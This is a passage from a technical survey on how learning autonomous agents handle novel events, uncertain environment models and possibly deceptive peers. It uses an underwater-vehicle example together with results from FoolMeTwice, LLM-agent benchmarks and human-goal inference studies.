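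Other agents in the programme showed a similar pattern. Holder and colleagues conclude that how well an agent copes with a change does not directly depend on how accurately it detects the change. Some agents did well because their methods didn't rely on whatever had changed. This is encouraging for simple, robust designs, but a goal-driven autonomy agent that misses a change won't form the new goal the change may call for.

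Novelty can also hurt an agent that follows a fixed strategy. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) ran tournaments between fixed strategies before and after changing the game's rules. They tested 30 strategies under 20 payoff changes in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, and ten strategies under five rule changes in two-player poker. Some strategies held up much better than others, and success under the original rules did not guarantee success under new ones.

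More recent tests use agents built on large language models. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, gave seven models tasks to complete by typing commands on a computer. For each task, the researchers started from a successful solution, found a condition it depended on, and changed the computer so that the condition no longer held. For example, they might make a folder read-only if the solution needed to write to it. They kept a changed task only if the original solution failed and another solution worked.

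Average success fell on the changed versions of all three sets of tasks, from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent on the first, 63.6 to 37.6 per cent on the second, and 56.2 to 39.8 per cent on the third. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell from 97.0 to 74.5 per cent on the first set. Performance on the original tasks poorly predicted how well models adapted. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original version of the first set (94.5 against 92.7 per cent) but much worse on the changed version (61.9 against 74.7 per cent).

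Telling the agents exactly what had changed recovered an average of 71.7 per cent of the lost performance, but the agents had often noticed the change without being told. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80 per cent of runs. GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent of runs, compared with 47.1 per cent for Grok-4.20. In terms of goal-driven autonomy, the two models detected discrepancies about equally well, but Grok-4.20 was worse at explaining and responding to them.

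*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice when a rule they have learned stops being true. An agent repeatedly chose among four actions. A hidden rule determined the right choice, and the agent could investigate the rule by trying out cases of its own. Partway through, the rule changed without warning. A new factor replaced one that had mattered, and the effect of another factor reversed.

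Gemini-3.8-Flash did best, scoring 67.3 on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100. GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9. Gemini-3.8-Flash also led at identifying what had changed, scoring 63.7 per cent to GPT-6 Sol's 47.6 per cent. Investigating more cases did not guarantee a better result. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried the most, averaging 113 against 88 for Gemini-3.8-Flash, but scored only 52.9.

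When Wang and colleagues kept the rule the same throughout, the average score rose by just 6.2 points. The unannounced change therefore accounts for only part of the difficulty, and many of the agents had trouble learning the rule in the first place.

These tests measure how agents cope with missing kinds of event and with familiar things that start to behave differently. They don't address undecided goals, because the evaluators always know what counts as success. The scores also don't measure whether an agent stayed within its limits. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent can complete a task through harmful actions, and that their results don't establish that agents can adapt reliably to several changes at once or in very long tasks. The evaluators also have to think of every change they introduce, but the true test would be a situation that nobody has considered. Holder and colleagues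 acknowledge this problem.

### Proofs that cover a whole set of environments

Designers can sometimes describe a set W of possible environments, rather than list every situation, and prove that the agent is safe in all of them. For example, "any current of up to 1 metre per second, in any direction" covers infinitely many currents. The argument is that a broad enough set will include situations that nobody has imagined individually.

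This is a strong reply for unseen combinations and for quantities that vary within known limits. But it requires that W contain the real environment and that some plan be safe throughout W. These conditions conflict. A larger W is more likely to contain the real environment, but a plan must then be safe in more environments, so the number of safe plans can only stay the same or shrink.

An invented requirement for the underwater vehicle shows how fast they can run out. Suppose the vehicle must always be able to reach its safe point within 20 minutes (1,200 seconds). Its top speed is 2 metres per second, like the Iver2's, and in the worst case the current flows directly against it. If the current can reach c metres per second, the vehicle may go no further from the safe point than:

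d = (2 − c) × 1,200 metres

| Strongest current in W (metres per second) | Greatest permitted distance (metres) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,800 |
| 1.0 | 1,200 |
| 1.5 | 600 |
| 1.9 | 120 |
| 2.0 | 0 |

Suppose the far edge of the survey region is 1,000 metres from the safe point. If the designers assume a current of at most 1 metre per second, they can prove that the whole survey is safe. If the real current reaches 1.2 metres per second, which is outside W, the return from the far edge takes 1,250 seconds and the vehicle exceeds its limit by 50 seconds. The proof is still valid, but it covers only the conditions in W.

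If the designers had assumed a current of up to 1.5 metres per second, this would not have happened, but the vehicle could then have surveyed only the part of the region within 600 metres. If W includes currents above 2 metres per second, the vehicle isn't guaranteed to hold its position even at the safe point, so the only safe choice is not to launch it.

Widening the range of currents also doesn't cover the fishing net, because a net is not a current. The designers could add environments in which something invisible might grip the vehicle anywhere, but then no plan that involves leaving the dock would be safe. They still have to decide which kinds of event to include. And no matter how many environments W includes, it doesn't determine what the vehicle should do about the sinking boat.

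Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes safe policy improvement, in which the agent keeps every model of the environment that is plausible given the data so far. It adopts a new way of acting only if it can show an improvement over its current behaviour under all of those models. Delgrange notes that such methods need a great deal of data and do not scale to general environments.

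The data may also come from the wrong places. Delgrange describes a delivery robot that learned mainly in a warehouse's main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but forklifts, which the robot has never seen, also use it. Delgrange proposes, as future research, that the system track where data supports its model well and mark routes like the shortcut as uncertified. Delgrange accepts that no model of the world can anticipate every new configuration.

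Designers can reduce the trade-off by proving different results under different assumptions. In the invented example, they could prove that the vehicle can complete the survey if the current stays below 1 metre per second, and that it can at least hold its position at the safe point if the current stays below 2 metres per second. The vehicle would then have to measure the current to know which result applies. If it uses those measurements to narrow W at sea, the proof depends on what the vehicle has learned.

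## What changes when the agent learns its environment model

The vehicle's model already includes a number for the current, so the agent only has to learn its value. Learning about a fishing net is harder because the agent has to add a kind of event that its model lacks. *Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) describes FoolMeTwice, an agent that can do this for simple events. It is based on ARTUE, the original goal-driven autonomy agent.

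One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that comes across an oil plume, which it has no model of. The vehicle could spend hours surfacing to report the plume. If it first learned how the plume spreads, it could look for the source.

### How FoolMeTwice learns about an unknown event

An event in FoolMeTwice's model has preconditions and effects, and it occurs as soon as all its preconditions are true. The agent explains the past by building a history that places events between its own actions and observations. The history is inconsistent if a fact changes and no action or event in the history causes the change.

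In MudWorld, one of the two simulated test domains, a robot crosses a six-by-six grid in which some squares are muddy. Mud halves the robot's speed until it leaves the muddy square, but the robot's initial model doesn't include this event. The robot can't see mud directly, but it receives a clue when it enters a square next to a muddy one.

Suppose the robot's speed suddenly halves. A search program, DiscoverHistory, tries to make the history consistent by adding known events, removing events it had assumed, or changing its assumptions about the starting state. The model can stay as it is if the program finds a consistent history; otherwise, the agent concludes that an event missing from its model has occurred.

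Molineaux and Aha explained the reasoning in a 2013 workshop paper. An observation can contradict the agent's expectations because the agent made a wrong assumption about something it could not see. It contradicts the model itself only if no set of assumptions would fit the observation. Testing every set would take too long, so FoolMeTwice treats a failed search for a fitting set as evidence that the model is wrong.

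The agent then works out when the unknown event happened. Its search may insert a patch, a placeholder event that produces the unexplained fact and changes nothing else. A patched history is still inconsistent, so the agent assigns a penalty to each change and looks for the least inconsistent history.

| Change to the history | Cost |
|---|---|
| Add or remove a known event, or assume a different starting state | 1 |
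| Abandon an event that the agent learned earlier | 5 |
| Insert a patch for an unknown event | 10 |

The agent chooses the history with the lowest total cost, so it picks one with nine ordinary changes over one with a single patch. The costs reflect the designers' view that a known event is a more plausible cause than an unknown one.

The patch shows what the unknown event did and roughly when. To find the event's preconditions, the agent uses a variant of FOIL, a program that learns logical rules from examples. The trigger must lie between the last sign of normal speed and the first sign of reduced speed, so the agent collects the states in that interval as possible triggers. It does the same for every other unexplained slowdown and treats all remaining states as examples that did not trigger the event. The program then adds facts to a rule one at a time until the rule matches at least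 one possible trigger for each slowdown and none of the remaining states. If one rule can't cover every slowdown, the program learns several.

Finally, the agent adds the new event to its model. The planner can now route the robot around mud, and the explanation generator can attribute a later slowdown to mud. The agent updates its model only between scenarios. If it can't explain the same fact in a later scenario, it deletes every event it had learned for that fact and learns new ones from all its examples so far.

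The other domain, Satellites, involves spacecraft that photograph targets. A lens breaks if its target is too bright, and repairing it takes 10 units of time, compared with 1 for turning a satellite. The agent can't observe the brightness, but a flare during calibration reveals it. Molineaux and Aha ran ten repetitions in each domain, with 25 test scenarios. After one training scenario, the agent completed the tests significantly faster than with its initial model. Within five, it had achieved more than 90 per cent of the improvement possible with a complete model.

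These results measure speed, not the accuracy of the learned events. Molineaux and Aha note that even an inaccurate model may improve the agent's plans, so a faster robot may still have false beliefs about mud. Each domain had only one missing event and no other agents, and events always happened when their preconditions were true. The results do not extend to events that happen only some of the time, other agents' deliberate actions, or conditions that involve numbers, such as a current above a certain speed.

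The agent can also learn when it shouldn't. If the search reaches its depth limit before finding a valid explanation, the agent infers an event that never happened. If an observation is ambiguous, the agent may accept a wrong explanation and learn nothing. For example, a vehicle that mistakes a fishing net for a current would never learn about nets, because the wrong explanation has a penalty of only 1.

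### Why earlier proofs no longer apply

Let h be the agent's history of actions and observations, and let b(M, h) be the beliefs it reaches by explaining h with model M. In Cox's notation, its next goal is then:

g′ = β(b(M, h), g)

Suppose the designers prove before launch that the agent always chooses an acceptable goal when it uses model M₀. The agent then learns an event, and its model becomes M₁. Even if the function β and the observations stay the same, b(M₁, h) can differ from b(M₀, h) and lead to a different goal. The proof still holds for M₀, but the agent now uses M₁. Before relying on the result for M₁, the designers have to show that the change preserves the property or check the agent again.

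Proofs about plans have the same weakness. The GRAVITAS battery proof, for example, would not protect a vehicle that wrongly learned that a route uses little energy.

Designers can't solve this by checking every model the agent might learn. Three yes-or-no facts have eight combinations. A learned event either occurs or doesn't occur in each, so a single event has 2⁸ = 256 possible conditions. Four facts give 65,536 conditions, and five give about 4.3 billion. Restricting the agent to simple rules reduces the number but may exclude the correct rule.

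### How one wrong event changes the goal

A hypothetical extension of the Chesapeake Bay trial shows how this can happen. The vehicle works alone for a week and updates its model after each survey, as FoolMeTwice does after each scenario. In the model it has at launch, every vessel within range makes engine noise, and a hostile vessel also emits pings.

On three surveys, the vehicle detects pings but no engine noise. The pings are sonar from a distant research ship mapping the seabed, and they carry further than the sound of its engine. No history built from known events fits these observations, so the agent inserts a patch each time and then looks for the conditions that produce pings.

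| Survey | After dark | Near the channel | Engine noise | Pings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The research ship happened to work at night that week, so darkness is the only difference between the surveys with pings and those without. The agent adds an event to its model in which pings begin after dark.

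The sixth survey takes place after dark, near the channel. A hostile vessel approaches, pinging, with its engine running. The model already predicts pings, so they produce no discrepancy. The engine noise does produce one, but the agent attributes it to a passing vessel and continues its survey, as the Iver2 did in the neutral trials. With the model it launched with, the agent would have inferred a hostile vessel from the same sounds and retreated.

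The goal rules still make the vehicle retreat whenever it believes a hostile vessel is near, so checking them again would reveal nothing wrong. The learned event has instead broken the property that links what the agent perceives to what it believes:

□((P ping ∧ P engine_noise) ⇒ ◇B hostile_near)

The agent could have learned a different rule from the same five surveys. "After dark, if there is no engine noise, pings begin" fits them equally well and would have preserved the retreat. The learning program stops at the shorter rule because adding the engine-noise condition rules out no further examples. The surveys cover only four of the eight combinations of facts, so 16 of the 256 possible conditions fit them. Half of those 16 predict pings on the sixth survey.

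A quiet night would contradict the learned event, but the agent might still keep the event. Abandoning it carries a penalty of 5. If the model allows for a faulty sonar, the agent can instead explain the silence by assuming a fault, which carries a penalty of 1.

An agent could instead keep several possible rules until it has enough evidence to choose one. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) tested this on 24 simulated devices. Each device had two stages, and each stage had a hidden rule for which combinations of four settings it accepted. The controller started with a wrong rule and six observations of each stage. It could then try some settings, pay for a test, or pay for a backup that always completed the task. In one recorded case, 20 rules for the first stage and nine for the second fitted the observations.

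Hwang and Won had GPT-6 Astra propose a corrected rule for each stage. They compared a controller that treated the proposal as certain with one that gave it half the weight and spread the other half evenly across all the rules that fitted. Without any tests, the second controller's total cost was 2.14 per cent lower. This reduction is small and came from only some of the devices. But wrong guesses had minor consequences here because the backup always worked, and a vehicle that misjudges a hostile vessel may have no backup.

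In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026), a robot also treats additions to its model as uncertain. When it can't reach its goal with its current model, it guesses what is missing and includes actions in its plan to test the guesses the plan depends on. This is safer than adding a guess to the model without testing it, if the test itself is safe. The underwater vehicle, for example, might have to wait near a hostile vessel to find out whether night-time pings are harmless.

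### How the agent's choices affect what it learns

A learning agent gathers evidence only from the situations it enters. If the MudWorld robot wrongly learned that every square along the edge of the grid is muddy, it would avoid the edge whenever it could and might never enter a dry square that would disprove the rule. An overcautious rule can therefore last a long time. If the agent wrongly learns that a danger is harmless, it may run into the danger and correct its model, but only after harm has occurred.

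Hwang and Won's devices are a simple example of this problem. The second stage runs only if the first succeeds, so a controller that chooses bad settings for the first stage learns nothing about the second. To test the second stage, it must reset the device and get through the first stage. On an isolated task, this extra work could cancel out the benefit of testing, but over a series of tasks the information could make it worthwhile.

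The controllers also learned a great deal from ordinary work. A controller that initially gave every compatible rule equal weight and bought no tests had a lower total cost than one that favoured GPT-6 Astra's proposal and chose its tests carefully. Giving too much weight to one early guess can therefore raise the total cost by more than good testing reduces it.

T-ARTUE, the agent that learned its goal rules from an expert, had a related weakness. According to Powell and colleagues, it was less likely to ask for advice when a new situation closely resembled one it had stored. If it had stored the wrong goal for a situation, it would ask few questions when similar situations came up later. This may help explain why the agent sometimes failed badly without the expert's criticism.

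Agents can deliberately look for missing evidence. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that does this in ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. When a prediction fails, the agent stops its plan and briefly collects related examples before repairing its model. It can also experiment with actions whose effects it has rarely seen or has found inconsistent. A failed experiment does little damage in a test environment, but a vehicle at sea needs some way to decide which experiments are too dangerous, and its model may be too incomplete to predict this.

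### When the environment changes during learning

In MudWorld and Satellites, the rules of the environment stayed the same while the agent learned them. At sea, conditions can change and make old measurements misleading. Suppose the vehicle must still meet the invented requirement that it can always reach its safe point within 20 minutes, but it now estimates the current by averaging all its hourly measurements. It uses that estimate to limit its distance from the safe point.

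For 200 hours, the current is 0.5 metres per second. It then rises to 1.5 metres per second and stays there, flowing directly against the vehicle as it returns.

| Hours since the change | Estimated current (metres per second) | Permitted distance (metres) | Actual return time from that distance (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1,800 | 60 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 1,560 | 52 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1,200 | 40 |
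| 1,000 | 1.33 | 800 | 27 |

After 1,000 hours, or almost six weeks, the vehicle still allows itself to go too far. If it averaged only the last 24 hours, it would adapt within a day, but it would also forget a storm from the previous week. If it instead assumed the strongest current it had ever measured, it would react quickly to a stronger current, but a single storm would permanently shrink the area it could survey.

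FoolMeTwice has a different difficulty with change because it looks for rules that fit all the examples it has collected. If a state used to trigger an event and no longer does, no rule built from the same facts can fit both the old and new examples. The agent would have to discard old examples or learn what caused the change. It would also have to tell a lasting change from a rare event, which may be impossible from the first few observations.

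### Learning which goals to choose

Learning an environment model changes the agent's goals indirectly, through its beliefs. An agent can also learn the goal rules themselves, which changes β. The property that the agent retreats when it believes a hostile vessel is present can then fail, even if all its beliefs are true.

T-ARTUE shows how easily this can go wrong. Each situation it stored contained 40 to 70 facts, but usually only one to five were relevant to the goal. It weighted every fact equally at first and adjusted the weights when the expert confirmed a general rule or corrected a mistake. Until then, the irrelevant facts together greatly outweighed the relevant ones.

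Other agents learn more of the goal loop. In *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha present an agent for a complex video game that learns both what counts as a discrepancy and how to resolve it. It could significantly outperform versions of itself with parts removed. Learning what counts as a discrepancy is a particular safety concern because the agent could learn to ignore a warning sign. The agent in *Learning from Demonstration for Goal-Driven Autonomy* learns its expectations, explanations and goals from demonstrations. Its designers have less knowledge to write by hand, but the demonstrations may not include the situation where the agent most needs the right goal.

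*Self-Evolving Software Agents* (2026) goes further, combining a belief-desire-intention agent with a language model that writes code. A separate module monitors the agent's experience for needs that its current knowledge, goals and actions can't meet. The module can then add goals and policies for selecting intentions, and change how the agent interprets what it perceives and which actions it can take. Several assumptions behind a proof about the original agent could therefore stop being true at once.

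In one respect, a learned goal rule is easier to catch than a learned event. An operator who reads the new rule "do not retreat from pings" will see the danger, while the event "after dark, pings begin" looks like a harmless fact about the sea. But some agents don't store their goal rules in a form that people can easily read. T-ARTUE chooses goals by making weighted comparisons with many stored cases, so an operator might have to test it to find out what it has learned.

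### When keeping a wrong model is more dangerous

Stopping the agent from learning after launch preserves the proof, but it also leaves any error in the model uncorrected. Without learning, a MudWorld robot keeps driving into mud and a satellite controller keeps breaking lenses.

The errors can be more serious in a car. The workshop volume that Aha co-edited in 2013 includes a simulation by Bobrow, Brinn, Burstein and Laddaga in which a car begins a turn and loses traction on ice. The basic driver turns the wheel further, as it would on a dry road, and crashes into a building. A second version detects that its predictions have failed and suspends its route. It switches to safety goals, steers in the direction of the slide and brakes until it regains control. It misses the turn but avoids the crash, then plans a new route. It also learns to treat ice as a hazard and drives around the next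 patch.

Although this demonstration is brief, it separates the benefit of responding to a failed prediction from the benefit of learning. On the first patch of ice, the car avoided a crash because it detected the failed prediction and already had safety goals and rules for regaining control. Learning helped only on the second patch. An agent with a fixed model could recover as the car did on the first patch, but it would lose traction again each time it met ice.

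Language-model agents can also persist with a bad assumption. Singh and colleagues found that agents that adapted poorly were more likely to repeat failed approaches and give up early. Training that included tasks in altered environments improved performance on alterations the agents had not seen. This training took place before deployment, so designers could still test the resulting agent first. But the training doesn't teach the agent about a particular net or current that it meets later.

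Learning could make the underwater vehicle safer by correcting some errors, or less safe by introducing others. With a fixed model, the vehicle would still retreat from the hostile vessel on the sixth survey, but it would increase thrust every time it ran into a net. A vehicle that learns might discover nets but also learn to ignore the hostile vessel. Engineers can investigate an error in the fixed model more easily, because every copy of the vehicle has it and they can reproduce it on shore. A learned error may exist in only one vehicle and may have appeared after anyone could last inspect it.

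## What changes when the agent learns about other agents

An agent's learned model of another agent can be wrong for the same reasons as its learned model of the environment, such as too few examples. But the other agent can also cause errors in the model on purpose.

Unlike a current, a vessel has a crew whose goal the vehicle has to infer, and the crew can change that goal at any time. If the crew notices the vehicle, a fishing boat might steer around it, while a hostile vessel might steer towards it. Data from weeks when nobody had noticed the vehicle may therefore be a poor guide to what happens once someone has. The crew may also be learning about the vehicle, in which case their response will differ from one meeting to the next. A hostile crew has a reason to look harmless, because the vehicle then stays within reach.

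### Inferring a goal from actions

An agent can infer a peer's goal with Bayes' rule, which determines how evidence should change a probability. The agent needs a starting probability for each possible goal and an estimate of how likely each action is under each goal. With two possible goals, the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after n actions = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here the odds are the probability that the peer is harmless divided by the probability that it is hostile. Each r is the probability of the observed action if the peer is harmless, divided by its probability if the peer is hostile. Multiplying the ratios assumes that, for a given goal, one action doesn't affect the probability of the next.

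In another hypothetical extension of the Chesapeake Bay trial, a vessel pings and then turns away. The vehicle's peer model predicts that a harmless vessel turns away 80 per cent of the time and a hostile one 20 per cent, so r = 4. If the vehicle starts with even odds, then after the vessel has turned away three times, the odds that it is harmless are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 64/65, or about 98.5 per cent.

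The vehicle would reach the same figure if a hostile crew turned away three times to mislead it. That figure would be wrong because the 20 per cent applies only to a hostile crew that isn't pretending.

The deception also delays the vehicle's recovery. Suppose the vessel now starts taking actions that are each four times as likely if it is hostile as if it is not. The vehicle needs to see five such actions before it is at least 90 per cent sure that the vessel is hostile, whereas it would have needed two if it had started from even odds.

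Designers can add a third possibility, a hostile crew that perfectly imitates a harmless one. In the right-hand column of the table, the vehicle initially assigns a probability of 50 per cent to a harmless crew, 40 per cent to an openly hostile one and 10 per cent to an imitator.

| Times the vessel has turned away | "Harmless", without imitators | "Harmless", with imitators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
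| 1 | 80% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 82.5% |
| Any number | Approaches 100% | Never exceeds 83.3% |

The limit exists because a perfect imitator and a harmless vessel act alike until the attack. For the same reason, the vehicle can't learn the 10 per cent figure, which has to come from intelligence reports or the designers' judgement, by watching the vessel. This caution has a drawback, because if the vehicle retreats unless it is 95 per cent sure that a vessel is harmless, it will retreat from every vessel that pings.

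In these calculations, the peer model stays fixed and only the belief about one vessel changes. If the vehicle also learns the peer model, a hostile fleet can influence how it interprets vessels it hasn't met yet. Suppose the designers start it with the equivalent of ten recorded vessels that pinged, eight of them hostile. If 30 more vessels then ping and pass, the hostile share in its records falls from 80 per cent to 20 per cent (8 of 40). The vehicle counted those 30 as harmless only because they didn't attack, but some may have been hostile vessels waiting to attack later.

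### Recognising opponents in air combat

The Tactical Battle Manager, the air-combat program in Aha's survey, uses what it infers about opponents to choose its goals. To infer which aircraft a hostile pilot is targeting, it picks the one whose angle from the hostile aircraft varies least over time, because an attacker keeps its target ahead and a fleeing aircraft keeps its pursuer behind. It then labels the behavior using rules written by experts. For example, it labels an aircraft as attacking if it faces its target and flies fast and high, and as evading if it faces away and flies fast and low.

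A change of label counts as a discrepancy. The program changes its goal if an aircraft it was not fighting begins to attack it from close range, but it ignores the new label if the aircraft is still far away.

Aha's survey includes an ablation study, in which the researchers replaced one part of the program at a time with a simpler version. One version recognised behavior only during the first 15 seconds. The full program won 99 of 200 four-against-four engagements against this version, lost 63 and drew 38. This was its narrowest margin in wins over any simplified version, but it was still statistically significant. Both sides could recognise behavior at the start, so the result shows the value of continuing to update beliefs about opponents during the fight.

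The study measured wins and aircraft destroyed, but not how often the labels were wrong or whether an opponent could exploit them. A pilot who knew the rules might turn away and dive to be labeled "evading", then turn back to attack.

Aha also describes a planner that "teases out" a hostile aircraft's behavior to distinguish it from other possible behaviors, which improved recognition. The researchers also used a learning algorithm to model missiles from observations. The program uses these models to decide how close to approach, and it may engage from a shorter distance if the opponent's missiles seem inferior. An opponent that never fired at long range might make its missiles look weaker than they are.

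### Predictions that widen when a person stops fitting the model

An agent can pass a formal safety check and still be wrong about a peer's goal. *Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a small electric car that considers three goals for a pedestrian: crossing the car's path, or walking alongside it in either direction. The car picks the most likely goal and predicts a path to it. A monitor then takes about a tenth of a second to calculate where the car could be during the next three seconds, and brakes if that region overlaps the predicted path.

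The monitor allows for errors in the pedestrian's measured position, but not for errors in the goal the car infers. Du and colleagues tested only cases in which the car had inferred the goal correctly, and they leave incorrect predictions to future work.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, had a robot estimate how well its model fits the person in front of it. The model gives the probability of each action u by a person at position x with goal θ:

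P(u | x; β, θ) = e^(βQ(x, u; θ)) / Σ e^(βQ(x, u′; θ))

Q measures how good an action is for someone with that goal, and the sum is over all actions u′ the person could take. For someone walking to a known place, Q falls as the route gets longer. In the model, the number β controls how likely the person is to choose the best action. The table gives the probabilities of three possible steps, one on the shortest route and two that make the route longer.

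| Step | β = 0.05 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the shortest route | 35.0% | 66.5% | over 99.99% |
| Lengthens the route by 1 unit | 33.3% | 24.5% | under 0.01% |
| Lengthens the route by 2 units | 31.7% | 9.0% | under 0.01% |

Researchers traditionally interpret β as the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as the robot's confidence in its model, because someone who takes a detour may be avoiding an obstacle that the robot doesn't know about. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule after every step. In the table, a step that lengthens the route by one unit is over 7,000 times more likely under β = 0.05 than under β = 10, so the robot's confidence would fall quickly. Its predictions then spread over a wider area, and it leaves the person more room. Older observations gradually lose weight, so confidence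 can recover.

To test this, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew to a goal. The quadcopter rejected any plan with an estimated collision probability above 1 per cent. They compared adaptive confidence against fixed β values of 0.05 and 10.

When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three versions performed similarly. When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the two fixed versions, which came closer to the person. In the last setting, people walked to two known goals and then an unknown one. The three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

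The guarantee has gaps. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person doesn't react to the robot, and the replayed walks could not have shown whether people do. They also estimate a plan's collision probability from its single riskiest moment. They acknowledge that this is optimistic, although frequent replanning reduces the danger.

The method also responds only to behavior that departs from the model's predictions. A hostile crew that imitates a harmless one behaves as the "harmless" model predicts, so the vehicle's confidence in that model would rise.

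### Calculating what a learner could come to believe

Before deploying an agent that learns, designers can ask which beliefs a peer's behavior could give it, and how soon. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, answer this by treating the learning algorithm as a dynamical system, the kind of mathematical model that engineers use for moving machines. A car's state includes its position, and steering changes it. Here the state is the robot's current estimate θ̂, and the person's behavior changes it:

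θ̂(t + Δt) = f(θ̂(t), x(t), u(t))

The function f is one update of the learning algorithm, x is the person's position and u is the action the robot observes. Bajcsy and colleagues combine the estimate and the position into a joint state, because the same action may be informative in one place and ambiguous in another.

The next step is reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system can reach. The designers choose a target, such as the robot being at least 90 per cent confident that the driver will turn left. The program works backwards from the target to find the sequences of human actions that lead there and how long they take. This gives a best-case learning time, if the person acts to help the robot learn, and a worst-case time, if the person acts to hinder it. The program can also work forwards from a starting estimate to find every estimate the robot could reach within a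 given period.

The worst case depends on which actions the person could take. If any action is possible, the person can abandon the original goal just to confuse the robot, which makes the result very cautious. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore usually consider only actions with at least a chosen probability under the person's true goal.

They demonstrated the method in four simulated settings. In the first, a self-driving car has to turn left at a junction, and an oncoming driver may turn or go straight. The car can guard against both possibilities throughout, which is slow, or guard against both for a short time and then commit to a plan for the more likely one. The table compares committing after a time chosen by rule of thumb with committing after the worst-case time to learn.

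| When the car commits | Initial belief about the driver | Distance left to the car's goal | Smallest gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| After 0.33 seconds | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| After 0.33 seconds | Even odds | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| After 0.33 seconds | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| After the worst-case time | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| After the worst-case time | Even odds | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
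| After the worst-case time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

The figures are averages, and a negative gap means a collision. Waiting for the worst-case time kept the average gap above half a metre even when the car started with the wrong belief, and the car still made more progress than if it had never committed. But the standard deviations were larger than the average gaps in all three worst-case rows, so the averages don't show that every run avoided a collision.

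Bajcsy and colleagues next examine a confidence-aware predictor like that of Fisac and colleagues. The robot's model assumes that a pedestrian in a bookshop is heading for the door, and they calculate how soon the robot could be 90 per cent sure that this model is wrong. Starting from even odds, the robot needed between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, even if the person made the error as obvious as possible. At the modeled walking speed, the person covers between 0.5 and 1.6 metres in that time. Learning took longest in cramped corners, where every step the person could take was consistent with walking to the door. It also took longer when the robot began with high confidence in its model. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot should be more cautious around people in confined spaces.

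In calculations for a living room with two possible destinations, a person who wants to reveal their goal to a robot turns towards the goal's side at once instead of taking the most direct path. To hide the goal for as long as possible, the person zigzags. Each step of the zigzag still has a probability above 15 per cent under the true goal, so a person can mislead the robot without doing anything that looks very unlikely.

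In the last setting, a robot estimates how much a person cares about avoiding obstacles compared with reaching a goal. It learns by online gradient descent, adjusting its estimate a little after each observation. When it began with a weight of 0.9 on avoiding obstacles, it needed about 4.7 seconds to learn that the true weight was 0.1, even in the best case. From a starting weight of 0.25, it could learn any other weight in under 2.2 seconds. Designers can therefore more than halve the time the robot holds a badly wrong belief by choosing a better starting estimate.

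Designers could use the same calculation to find how quickly a hostile peer can deceive an agent, by making a false belief the target. They could do this by hand for the vessel that turns away. The vessel needs at least three actions to take the vehicle from even odds to more than 95 per cent sure that the vessel is harmless. If the vehicle accepted at most one such observation a day from any vessel, the deception would take at least three days.

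The computation needed for the analysis grows quickly with the size of the system. Bajcsy and colleagues used only a few possible goals or a single adjustable weight, and they left problems with more dimensions to approximate methods. The driver and pedestrians in their models don't respond to the robot. The analysis also requires designers to know the learning rule and list the possible goals. If a peer's real goal is missing from the list, the agent can never learn it.

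### When both sides adapt

Statistical guarantees usually assume that new data will come from the same source as the old data. This assumption fails when an agent changes its behavior because of what it has learned and a peer responds to the change.

In an invented example, a patrol boat strays from its expected course by 100 metres plus a fraction k of the distance that the underwater vehicle keeps from it. The 100 metres does not depend on the vehicle. The vehicle keeps no distance on the first pass. After each pass, it sets its distance to the amount the boat just strayed.

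| Pass | Boat strays, k = 0.5 | Boat strays, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 m | 100 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 220 m |
| 3 | 175 m | 364 m |
| 5 | 194 m | 744 m |
| 10 | 200 m | 2,596 m |

The vehicle measures correctly every time, but it bases its distance on the previous pass, so the distance is too small. The error shrinks and the distance settles near 200 metres when k = 0.5, but when k = 1.2, each side's response provokes a larger one and the distance never settles. The boat follows a fixed rule. If its crew were also learning, k could change between passes, and a distance that had settled could start growing again.

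Modeling all the agents together avoids treating a peer's reaction as noise, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent can be in 100 positions, two agents have 10,000 joint states, three have a million and five have 10 billion. Including what the agents have learned about one another adds more states. Three agents hold six estimates, because each one estimates the other two, and if each estimate can take ten values, the million joint states become a trillion. An agent that learns from experience will never visit most of them.

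### Guarantees when peers react

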